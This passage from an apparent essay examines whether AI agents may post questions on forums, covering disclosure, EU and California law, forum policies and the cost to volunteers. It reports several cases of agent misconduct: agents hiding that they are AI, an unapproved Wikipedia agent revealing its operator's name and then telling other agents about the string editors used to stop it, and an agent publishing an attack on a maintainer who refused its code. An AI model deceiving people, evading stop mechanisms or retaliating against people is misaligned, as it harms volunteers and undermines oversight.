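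Even a large drop in answers would be a poor reason for an agent to hide that it is an AI. If volunteers would refuse to help once they knew, an agent that hides this gets their time by deceiving them.

### Whether disclosure is enough

One view is that an agent only needs to label itself honestly as an AI. People who object to helping an AI could then scroll past, so anyone who answered would have chosen to. The agent wouldn't need permission first, since people don't ask a forum's permission before each question and asking every member would be impractical.

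But a label lets people skip a post only after they have started reading it. Moderators have to look at the post whether or not they approve of agents, and other questions may get less attention as a result. In the earlier example, sixty people spent half a minute each on one post, and a label might have reduced that time but not eliminated it. The harm also grows with the number of posts, so a forum may reasonably refuse a thousand honest questions even if it would have welcomed any one of them.

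California's rules for automated telephone calls have separate requirements for disclosure and consent. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live person must introduce the call before a recorded message plays. That person must name the organisation, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message, and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. Google offers a weaker form of consent for its automated calls, letting businesses opt out.

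Forums can use their rules to consent to agents' questions, restrict them or refuse them. One of the r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators objected to the Zurich team because it had manipulated people without asking. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

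Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article argued that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not seeking consent, so the researchers could not defend themselves by saying that the moderators would probably have refused. The same applies to an operator who suspects that a forum would turn its agent away.

However, moderators can't consent to everything on their members' behalf. For an ordinary question, the forum's permission and a clear label seem sufficient, since each volunteer then decides whether to answer. An operator who is studying the volunteers themselves should tell them that they are taking part in research and let them decline. An operator who plans to put the answers in a private training set should say so in the original post, so that volunteers can make an informed choice about whether to reply.

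### The law in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required the providers of certain AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with one. The provider of Codex is OpenAI, not Balić, because a provider is the company or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name.

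The law does not mention forum questions, so whether it covers them depends largely on what counts as direct interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe interaction as a two-way exchange, which a machine may start and which can be as short as a single message and reply. An agent that posts a question and reads the answers fits this description well.

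Directness is harder to judge, but a question that an agent posts by itself is probably direct interaction. The guidelines' examples of covered systems include social media bots and coding agents that can interact directly with people. Direct interaction "typically" involves an exchange in real time or close to it, while a forum reply may take days. But a delay alone probably does not exempt a post, because the guidelines also cover agents that manage correspondence and suggest a label at the top of an agent's emails.

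An approval gate may affect whether the duty to disclose applies, because interaction is indirect when a person, rather than the system, passes on the AI's output. If Balić had read a draft, posted it himself and handled the replies, the duty would probably not have applied. Under the guidelines, however, the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. A person must properly review the text, send it and be the main party to the conversation. An operator who clicks "approve" and leaves the agent to deal with the answers would have a weak case for an exemption. Whether or not the duty applies, volunteers have reason to know that an agent ran the tests.

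Where the duty applies, the guidelines say that an agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. Providers who can't predict when their agent will meet people must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. A notice in the terms of service, a hidden watermark, or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. Each new reader should get the information at first contact, which is another reason to put it in the post. An exception applies when it is so obvious that the agent is a machine that almost no doubt remains, but a public forum is unlikely to qualify.

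The Act requires less of operators. Professional users must label some AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but a request for help with firmware hardly does that. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are exempt from users' duties. The rule on direct interaction does not require an agent to explain its purpose, list what it has tried or mention training.

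The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one need not tell participants which they are hearing. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might also be excluded, although ethical standards for research would still apply. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

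California's law covers much less. Unless the bot is disclosed, section 17941 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* makes it illegal to use one to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. Asking about a bootloader serves neither purpose, so an agent could pose as a human programmer without breaking this law. The law could apply to an agent like Kai Gritun when it sells its services, but not when it submits free code.

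The law also applies only to bots, which it defines as automated accounts where none or almost none of the posts are a person's work. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that uses its operator's everyday account, as Codex did.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed most of these gaps. It would have required anyone using a bot that could pass for human to ensure that the bot disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not mislead people about its identity. Each violation could have cost $1,000. A committee shelved the bill on 29 August 2025.

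A law that did pass, in September 2026, bars businesses with annual revenue above $500 million from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). It protects customers who go to a company for help, but not volunteers approached by a company's agent.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules for their models that apply wherever the models are used. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating false impressions through selective framing. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under these rules, Claude would not have been allowed to tell the TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight.

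OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is less clear about strangers. In its 2025 versions, the main honesty rule is that the model should not mislead the user by lying or withholding something important, though the user can override this default. The document also says the model shouldn't pretend to be human, but in a passage about showing empathy in conversation. A volunteer on a forum is not the user, so the protection is less direct than in Anthropic's version.

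Both documents address lies more clearly than omissions. Codex wrote nothing false in issue 1067, yet the issue misled Shaked about who had written it. Anthropic's rule on false impressions might cover a case like this if the model meant to mislead, but an agent that uses the account it was given may have no such intention. An operator who wants volunteers to know that an agent wrote a post has to require the label, either in the agent's instructions or in the software that publishes its posts.

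## What forums allow

Readers can see from a clear label that an agent is asking, but the forum still decides whether to allow the question. Most forums wrote their rules to deal with people who paste a chatbot's text under their own names. An agent's question raises two issues, who controls the account and who wrote the words, and many rules address only one. When Codex posts through Balić's login, Codex writes the question but the account is Balić's. If Balić rewrote the question himself, nothing in the post would show that an agent was involved.

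Some forums ban generated text, some label it, and some want a person to vouch for it. Wikipedia requires approval before an automated account starts work. A few new sites are only for agents.

### Bans on generated text

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content in 2022. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, Stack Overflow says in its help pages that users expect a human author, that generated text cannot reliably cite its sources, and that anyone who wants an AI's answer can easily get one elsewhere.

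Those are reasons to refuse answers, but the ban covers questions too. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of what changed after the ban, describes it as a prohibition on using ChatGPT to generate questions or answers. Werdmuller (2024), in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, quotes a press report that the ban also applied to rewording. On that reading, an agent is not allowed even to tidy up a question its operator drafted.

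The published reasons don't fit questions well. Askers seldom need to cite anything, and an agent that asks after an unsuccessful search does so because the answer is not easy to get elsewhere. A ban on generated questions makes more sense as a way to protect volunteers' time. According to DevClass, Stack Overflow has itself used an experimental AI tool, Question Assistant, to help users frame their questions. A user could therefore get AI help with a question from the site but not from their own agent.

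The rules also vary within Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. In February 2024 Stack Exchange planned a minimum network-wide policy requiring answers that used AI to cite it. Each site could adapt that policy or ask for a banner telling users that AI content was not allowed. A rule about citing AI in answers gives little guidance on questions from agents, so an agent's operator has to check the rules of the site it uses.

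Stack Overflow's moderators enforce the ban, and according to the report Werdmuller quotes, the company encouraged them to use AI-detection software. The ban seems to have changed behaviour. *Unraveling the Impact* compared posts on Stack Overflow and Reddit and found that Stack Overflow's users wrote their answers differently afterwards. This evidence is about people's answers, though, and an agent running overnight may never have seen the rule.

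Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss articles, added a rule to its guidelines in March 2026 banning AI-generated and AI-edited comments because the site is for "conversation between humans". The site's moderator, who posts as dang, had written in 2025 that Hacker News had never allowed bots or generated comments, apart from one official account. The moderator was then reluctant to add a formal rule, partly because the subject was changing fast and users were handling it well by themselves.

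The guideline mentions only comments, but in July 2026 dang described the rule as covering any generated text on the site itself. An agent therefore may not ask a question there. The rule also excludes machine drafts that a person has read and corrected, so an approval gate does not help, and the operator would have to write the question. This takes longer, but an operator who can write it probably understands the problem well enough to discuss it.

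Enforcement depends on readers flagging posts and on the judgement of the moderator, dang. When the guideline was new, dang wrote that the rules have grey areas that call for caution and that the site deliberately avoids making them precise. By July, dang was planning to ask people why they had flagged a post and to include suspected AI writing as one of the choices. The site had always resisted tagging posts, but dang did not rule it out.

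Readers often have only a writer's style to judge by, and style can mislead them. In the July discussion, a user who had criticised AI-written documents replied at length to another commenter, then looked through that person's earlier comments and decided that an AI was writing them. The commenter denied it. A technical question is probably harder to judge by style than an opinion, because much of it may be logs and code.

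### Labels

Reddit labels accounts rather than text. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an "App" label (PPC Land, 2026). Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Reddit also encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate, much as Balić suggested for GitHub.

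The operator of a stuck agent should therefore register its account and read the rules of the community where it will ask. Reddit has no sitewide rule against AI-written text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left communities to set their own standards. Some communities are strict, including r/changemyview, where the Zurich researchers broke a ban on AI comments.

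Reddit removes about 100,000 spam and malicious bot accounts a day, as it did before the announcement. The new checks apply to accounts that look automated but that nobody has registered as automated. PPC Land notes that these may include web agents, which browse the site as a person would. Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind such an account and may restrict the account if the check fails.

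One possible check is a passkey, which requires someone to do something physical to sign in, such as touching a phone. Another is an outside service that uses biometrics to confirm that the user is a distinct person, without learning their name. Reddit would use government identity documents only where the law requires them.

A passkey shows only that somebody was present at one moment, so an operator could touch the phone and then let the agent carry on posting. The checks could also flag real people as bots. One Reddit user said she lost her Instagram account after that site mistook her for a bot, and that she had not got it back by sending videos of herself. Reddit counts it as evidence when commenters accuse an account of being a bot, so people could use false accusations to harass those they disagree with.

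According to Help Net Security, Reddit moved the App label from apps' posts to their profiles on 31 March, so an agent with the label still needs to identify itself in the question.

The EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, labels the text instead. Its first policy required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. The EA Forum (2026) replaced that policy on 3 July, after two problems arose. Some people who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text below a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

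The forum now runs each post through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Depending on the score, a post gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can save a draft to see which label it would get, and ask the moderators to review a label they think is wrong. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing go unlabelled, which reduces the risk of labelling a person's work by mistake.

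The moderators had already used Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate", though this is their impression rather than a measured error rate. They chose broad bands partly so that the labels would not depend on Pangram being or staying perfectly accurate. Detection may get harder. In a 2025 comment on LessWrong's policy on AI writing, someone who seemed to review submissions wrote that new models had made AI text much harder to recognise within a month or two.

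Even a perfect detector would identify only the source of the words. One reader of the EA Forum's policy objected that people can adopt an AI's faulty reasoning and restate it in their own words, or use AI to express ideas they have checked carefully. Another replied that he still wanted to know whose words he was reading, because he came to the forum for contact with people. Balić's retyped question would get no label, while a question from someone who asked a model to improve their English might get one. A label also wouldn't show who was operating an agent or what the answers were for.

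### A person who vouches

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has a section of its policy addressed to AI agents. It allows an agent to type and submit a post and appear as a co-author, but the agent must work with a person who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the text and vouches for the result. The main author must be a person who already has an account.

As a rough guide, the forum expects people who write with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. A 300-word question would take at least six minutes, which is longer than a glance at a draft but little burden for an operator who needs the answer. First-time writers may not submit any AI text, so an operator cannot join just to post an agent's question. The forum has since adopted a new policy that, according to the EA Forum, requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections. The policy's section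 on agents is unchanged.

The section's one exception allows an agent to post without a human partner if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This holds even if someone would rather keep the information secret. The exception is more likely to apply to an agent that exists in only one copy, matches or exceeds the most advanced AI that experts know of, and is unknown to the public. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator.

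This exception is for agents that have something to tell people, so it doesn't help an agent stuck on a bootloader. LessWrong can waive its own requirement for a human author, but it can't release an agent from an operator's instruction to keep something private. An agent could also be wrong about the value of what it knows, or someone could have planted the information to get it published. Commenters mostly welcomed the section. One said it was the first policy they had seen that accounted for the possibility of agents reading the terms and acting on them. Another wanted the exception to cover posts that would benefit animals or AI systems.

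Discourse, a company that makes forum software, has a stricter rule on the forum where people discuss its products. In a text file for visiting agents, it tells them not to create accounts by themselves and to post only when a person "explicitly asks you to perform that exact action". An instruction to fix the firmware doesn't authorise a post about it, so Codex's overnight issue would have broken this rule. An operator who reads a finished draft and tells the agent to publish it would seem to satisfy the rule.

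According to the same file, agents should fetch only the pages they need and pause when the server reports too many requests. The file also recommends a tool that connects agents to the forum and accounts for each user's permissions. The tool gives the site some technical control, but otherwise the site depends on agents reading and following the file.

Moderators cannot easily check whether a person has really vouched for a post. The EA Forum's trouble with false claims of careful editing suggests that some people will vouch for text they have barely read. Requiring a person to vouch is still useful because it identifies someone who can answer follow-up questions and whom moderators can ban.

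### Approval in advance

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, if the community approves them and a person supervises them. One early bot turned census data into short articles about most American towns. Advance approval suits this kind of work because an operator can describe it before it starts.

In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it edited articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and wrote several new ones. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's blog, which listed the articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight as its own work. Volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing and raised it with the account on 6 March. The agent replied that it was an AI built on Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a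 model act by itself, and then posted a notice saying so on its user page.

An editor posted a string of characters meant to stop Claude-based systems, and the agent went quiet. Another editor blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot (Gizmodo, *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, 2026). The agent's blog later described the block as fair.

A blocked user can normally still write on their own discussion page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent asked there what it was for. The agent answered at length and gave its operator's full name, which nobody had requested, according to The Wikipedian. Publishing the name may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, and records of the agent's code indicated that the operator had changed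 the code between the two posts. The agent then accused the editors of incivility and harassment in a posted complaint, and they removed its access to the discussion page too.

The operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could add them. He had told it to edit but had not approved its choice of articles or its changes. He considered the block an overreaction. He also said he might have suggested that the agent write about the experience, so the agent's public protest is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

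The TomWikiAssist case shows what can happen when an agent's operator is absent, although the agent was contributing articles rather than asking for help. The Wikipedian judges that the dispute caused far more trouble than the edits did. Much of the dispute was about who ran the agent and why, which an application for approval would have established at the start.

On 20 March, after the block, editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted its better-known AI rule, which bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text. People may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to help with translations. An agent that asked a question on a discussion page would not break this rule, but it would still be running an automated account without approval.

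The approval system works only if operators apply or editors notice that they haven't. Editors could spot older bots because they edited very fast or made a great many edits, but an agent can keep to a person's pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which connected through home internet addresses and ignored warnings. They blocked it too. In a long debate about such accounts, one editor argued that it makes no practical difference whether an account belongs to an AI or to a person pretending to be one. An operator also can't describe a question for approval before the agent gets stuck, but could seek approval for a kind of question and a maximum number of posts.

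| Site | Can an agent post a question? | Who or what checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | No, the ban covers generated questions | Moderators, with detection software | Hard to prove who wrote a question |
| Hacker News | No, a person must write it | Readers' flags and a moderator | Readers judge by style |
| Reddit | Yes, with a registered account, if the community agrees | Automated signals, user reports and human checks | A person can pass a check for an agent |
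| EA Forum | AI-written text may appear with a label | Detection software | Identifies the source of the words, not the asker |
| LessWrong | Only with a human main author | Moderators | A person may vouch without reading closely |
| Discourse's own forum | Only if a person requests that exact post | Largely the agent itself | Depends on agents obeying |
| Wikipedia | Only from an approved account | Volunteer editors | Slow, careful agents can escape notice |

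### Forums built for agents

An agent that these sites turn away can ask other agents on Stack Overflow for Agents, the separate service that opened in June 2026. The operator signs in with a Stack Overflow account and claims the agent, whose profile then shows the operator's name and reputation. The agent reads an instruction file that explains how to log in, start a session and send requests.

Suppose Codex had used the service for the stalled firmware. It would first have searched for the fault. If another agent had recorded a solution, Codex could have tried it and reported back. Otherwise, it would have drafted one of three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem. A "Today I Learned" records a problem that the agent has solved, including the failed attempts and the underlying cause. A Blueprint describes a design that works across many similar projects. Codex hadn't solved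 the problem, so it would have drafted a Question with its logs, the comparison with hello_world and the point where the program stopped.

The next step, human review, is the weakest. Balić was asleep, so a careful agent would have waited until morning. But Stack Overflow only instructs the agent to show its draft, and a model may misread or skip an instruction. By contrast, Balić's approval gate intercepts the post whatever the model does.

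Agents and developers who try a published solution report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or failed. According to *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by a programmer who uses coding agents every day, the service gives these reports more weight than votes. It keeps competing reports visible instead of marking one answer as correct, because a fix may work on one version of a chip and fail on another.

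On Stack Overflow, an agent's record affects its operator's standing, so an operator with a good reputation has a reason to read the agent's drafts and prevent careless reports. The incentive is weaker for newcomers, who have little reputation to lose. An agent that posts on an ordinary forum through a new account faces no comparable restraint.

Review also matters for privacy, because "Today I Learned" posts contain a full account of what the agent tried. Stack Overflow promotes the service to AI companies as a source of real failures and fixes for training their models, so operators should assume a post there may become training data. The company sells a separate product to firms that want to keep such knowledge private.

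There is little evidence of how much agents use Stack Overflow for Agents. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people eventually created agents on the service at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plug-in. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether that means a hundred new agents a day or ten thousand. According to the notes for PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a podcast episode from December 2026, agents use "Today I Learned" posts and Blueprints more than questions and answers. So far, agents seem to use the service more to record what they know than to ask for help.

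Stack Overflow's existing users reacted badly to its new service for AI agents. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* reports that, soon after the launch, the announcement on the site's discussion forum had a score of minus 48, and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, someone asked how the company would make money from users that don't look at advertisements. Another person pointed out that the company's terms of service banned AI agents from using its platform. Stack Overflow's ordinary questions and answers carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, which is part of what volunteers got in return for their work. Others objected that posts on the new service did not carry this licence.

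One weakness, according to the blog post, is that agents report their own results and may describe a failed fix as successful. An automated test of the repaired program would be better evidence. Still, the post's author thinks the underlying problem is real, having watched Claude Code spend fifteen minutes on a fault that a three-week-old GitHub issue had already resolved. The post claims that no open store of knowledge worked across different companies' agents, but InfoQ describes a rival, Mozilla's open-source cq, that seems to do so.

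Moltbook is a looser forum that resembles Reddit, but its members are agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. It grew quickly, and Meta bought it in March 2026. *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* describes agents there speculating about many topics, and argues that they could do more useful work by reporting errors and gaps in software documentation. According to Gizmodo, people direct most of the content.

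After it was blocked, TomWikiAssist used Moltbook to warn other agents about the string that editors had used to stop it. One agent replied with sympathetic advice. The warning was a kind of practical knowledge, but it served to help agents resist a community's attempt to stop them. A site that lets agents share solutions may also let them share ways around human control, so its moderators need to consider what a fix is for as well as whether it works.

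### Bans or labels

The case for a ban is clearest on sites meant for conversation. In the Hacker News debate, the user who criticised AI-written documents said he didn't know how to respond to gaps in them because he couldn't tell whether the author or the model had misunderstood something. This matters for questions too, because a good answer often depends on what the asker has misunderstood.

Another user replied that readers could paste an AI-written document into a chatbot and ask it questions. The critic answered that a chatbot can seldom explain why the author rejected an alternative. This objection is weaker when the post comes from an agent that is still running and has kept its logs, since the agent can report which tests it ran. It is still a good objection when neither the operator nor the agent is available to answer.

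A ban is also simple to explain, and a moderator can remove a generated post without judging its quality. Labeling generated posts does not limit their number.

The argument for labeling agents instead of banning them is that bans are easiest to enforce against agents that admit they are AI. TomWikiAssist confirmed that it was an AI when volunteers asked, and editors blocked it. Kai Gritun did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, and maintainers accepted its code. If disclosure gets an agent removed, an operator who badly wants an answer has a reason to hide that the agent is an AI. A labeled agent may get fewer replies, but it can stay on the forum.

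The EA Forum's moderators also oppose bans because some writers find AI very helpful for expressing their ideas and some readers don't mind the result. They also reject leaving everything to votes, because AI text can look like a good post until someone has spent time on it and found few ideas. They chose labels as a compromise, and say they will change the policy if poor AI posts keep increasing or if valued authors start to find the forum less useful.

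A forum's ban on agents is easier to defend now that agents can ask their questions on sites built for them. Those sites are a partial substitute at best, because agents have no firsthand experience of things like nursing a parent after an operation or walking a particular footpath in March.

On a discussion site such as Hacker News, the ban seems right, because a machine's question doesn't offer what members come for. The ban is harder to justify on a question-and-answer site that aims to collect solutions for later readers, because a fault that anyone can reproduce is worth documenting, whoever found it. A site like Stack Overflow could allow agents' questions if it required a label and a responsible operator for each post and limited how many each operator could submit. Until then, an operator whose agent is stuck can write the question themselves, which the ban on generated text allows.

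## What questions from agents cost volunteers

When agents ask questions on a forum, its members spend time handling them. The rule for deciding whether to post counts that time as E, the external cost, but the operator seldom sees it. Estimating it means accounting for everyone who handles a question.

### The work one question creates

People who open a new question read enough to decide whether they can help. A regular may recognise it and search for the older page that already answers it. If the question leaves out an important detail, such as a version number, somebody has to ask for it and come back for the reply. Volunteers may try to reproduce the fault before answering. A moderator may have to settle a complaint about the post or decide whether it breaks the forum's rules on AI.

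*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counted similar steps in the handling of 120,918 bug reports made to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. For every 100 reports with no known AI involvement, maintainers investigated the code about 70 times, suggested 53 fixes, ran 30 tests, asked for information 28 times and checked for duplicates 13 times, all within a month of the report. These counts exclude reading, which leaves no record.

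On a busy forum, reading a question may take more of volunteers' time than answering it. Suppose that 40 people each spend a minute reading an agent's question, and two others each spend 15 minutes answering it. The question takes 40 + 30 = 70 minutes of volunteers' time. If the operator spent two minutes approving the draft, volunteers spent 35 minutes for every minute the operator did.

These numbers are invented, but an agent could probably save people the most time by shortening the reading. A title and opening sentence that let readers decide in 15 seconds whether to read on would cut total reading time from 40 minutes to 10, while halving the answerers' work would save only 15 minutes. On an issue tracker with three maintainers, shortening the reading would save little, because few people read each post and almost all the time goes into investigating the problem.

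Some people read questions for pleasure or to learn, so the time they spend is not all wasted. They get less from a question based on a mistake, and it may take just as long. *IssueLighter* (2026) cites research on deep-learning compilers, which prepare AI models to run on particular chips. In that research, 41.7 per cent of the reports were false alarms, and developers took about as long to handle them as real faults.

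### When questions arrive faster than answers

The cost of one more question also depends on how busy the volunteers already are. Suppose they can answer 20 questions a day. If questions arrive at random, and some take much longer to answer than others, the standard formula for a simple queue gives the average time from question to answer, in days, as

1 / (20 − number of questions per day)

| Questions per day | Average time to an answer |
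|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 hours |
| 18 | 12 hours |
| 19 | 24 hours |
| 19.5 | 2 days |
| 22 | Keeps growing |

If a forum's volunteers can answer about 20 questions a day, an increase from 18 to 19 new questions a day doubles the average wait for an answer. At 22 a day, the backlog grows by about two questions a day and reaches 60 after a month, when a new question waits three days. If the strain drives some volunteers away and the rest can answer only 18 a day, the backlog grows twice as fast.

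On most forums, volunteers don't answer questions in order. New posts push older ones down the page, so when there are more questions than volunteers can answer, the excess tend to go unanswered. If a forum gets 22 questions and 20 answers a day, one question in eleven gets no answer, and it may be from a student who posted just before an agent did.

The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers, received 18 security reports within 24 hours in May 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, compared that with two months' worth of reports two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). His team tried to clear them quickly because nobody knew when the next such day would come.

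The effort of writing a question used to limit how many were posted. A person who needs an hour to write a clear question will ask only if the answer seems worth more than an hour. An agent can draft one in seconds for a few cents, so even an answer worth a dollar to its operator can justify a post. In the posting rule, C falls while E stays the same. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the same imbalance in code contributions as a tragedy of the commons, in which each contributor gains by using reviewers' limited time and together they exhaust it.

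Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for this effect in 294 widely used projects. They compared activity in 2025 with a projection based on trends from 2023 and 2024. People proposed 6.8 per cent more code changes than projected, or about 520 extra a week across the projects. Maintainers accepted a smaller share of them, and the acceptance rate for people who contributed only once was 18 per cent below the projection.

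The number of issues, which are closer to questions, was 8 per cent below the projection for the year, although it rose sharply towards the end. The projection is also less reliable for issues, because when Afroz and colleagues tested the method on 2024, before the change they were looking for, it still showed apparent effects. A comparison over time can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. There is therefore better evidence for a flood of code than for a flood of anything like questions.

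### What studies of maintainers have measured

In Liu and colleagues' data, the share of bug reports with identifiable AI involvement rose from 0.7 per cent in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The effect of AI use on maintainers depended on who had found the bug.

When a person ran into a bug and used AI to investigate or report it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report than they did for other reports to the same project in the same quarter. Maintainers asked for more information about these reports, even though they were more complete than average. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers had to separate what the person had observed from what the AI had guessed. The issue Codex filed would probably belong in this group, since Balić had run into the stalled firmware before the agent did.

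When an AI found the bug, maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions, and fewer than a fifth of these reports received any reply. Liu and colleagues think maintainers mostly ignored the reports, though they may instead have been easy to handle. Many came from reading code rather than from a failure that somebody had run into. Being ignored is a poor outcome for an agent that needs an answer, even if it takes little of volunteers' time.

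Maintainers can also reject bad code quickly. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that half of the rejected submissions were closed within about six hours, and the typical one received one comment. The burden was very uneven. Of 10,000 popular projects, only 76 had submissions that maintainers had marked as slop, and two of those projects accounted for about 42 per cent of those submissions. The true number is higher, because many maintainers reject such work without calling it slop.

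Security reports take much longer. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. He spoke of two to eight hours of unplanned work for a maintainer. If each report took two hours, a hundred would fill five 40-hour weeks. He also said that many of the people who submit these reports know too little to answer follow-up questions.

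Letting another AI do the first reading may save less time than it seems to. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden? (2026)* found that after projects adopted GitHub's automated code reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more code submissions and 14 per cent more comments on each.

None of these figures measures how much volunteer time a forum question takes. A question is easier to ignore than a security report. Skipping a report may leave users exposed, while nothing breaks if nobody answers an agent's question. Code also has to be maintained for years once a project accepts it. Two to eight hours would therefore be far too high an estimate for an ordinary question, though many more people may read one. As with reports and code, producing a plausible post takes less effort than finding out whether it is right.

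### curl's bug bounty

Stenberg's project, curl, used to pay bug bounties of $500 to $10,000 for reports of security flaws. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to identify a real flaw, and that this fell to one in 20 or 30 after people began using AI to write reports.

One false report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and fake output from a debugging session, and the function it described as faulty did not exist. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it. When he questioned people about such reports, he often got polite apologies evidently written by a chatbot, and felt that he was talking to "a proxy for a bot".

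He tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare AI use on a form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. Public shaming helped a little. The project finally closed the bounty at the start of February 2026 and reopened its reporting form in March without offering money.

The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the total number kept rising. By April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Removing the reward may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving. People working on more than 25 other projects told him they saw the same trend.

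Good reports strained the team too, because it could not dismiss them. For each one, someone had to check the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the fault entered the code and publish an explanation. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that more than one report a day was arriving, that he spent almost all his time on them, and that his wife had worried about his hours for the first time. He is paid to work on curl, but many maintainers of smaller projects do this work in their spare time.

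The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to features and documentation they had neglected. Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had received no complaints, though he said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. A forum that paused agents' questions for a month would run much less risk than curl did.

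### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Turning an agent away usually takes a minute, but in February 2026 it caused much more trouble for Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the software faster, in response to an issue marked "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Projects use that label for easy tasks that newcomers can learn from. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib did not accept contributions from agents.

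The account replied with a link to a blog post, published under the name MJ Rathbun, that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. According to Axios, the post attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity". A day later the account apologised and promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the technology news site Ars Technica then covered the attack using quotations he had never said or written. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

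It is unclear how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, quotes Shambaugh as saying that the agent wrote and published the piece autonomously. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody could know this without seeing the agent's instructions. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to an "alleged" agent and pointed out that people had passed off their own posts as AI behaviour on Moltbook.

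The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

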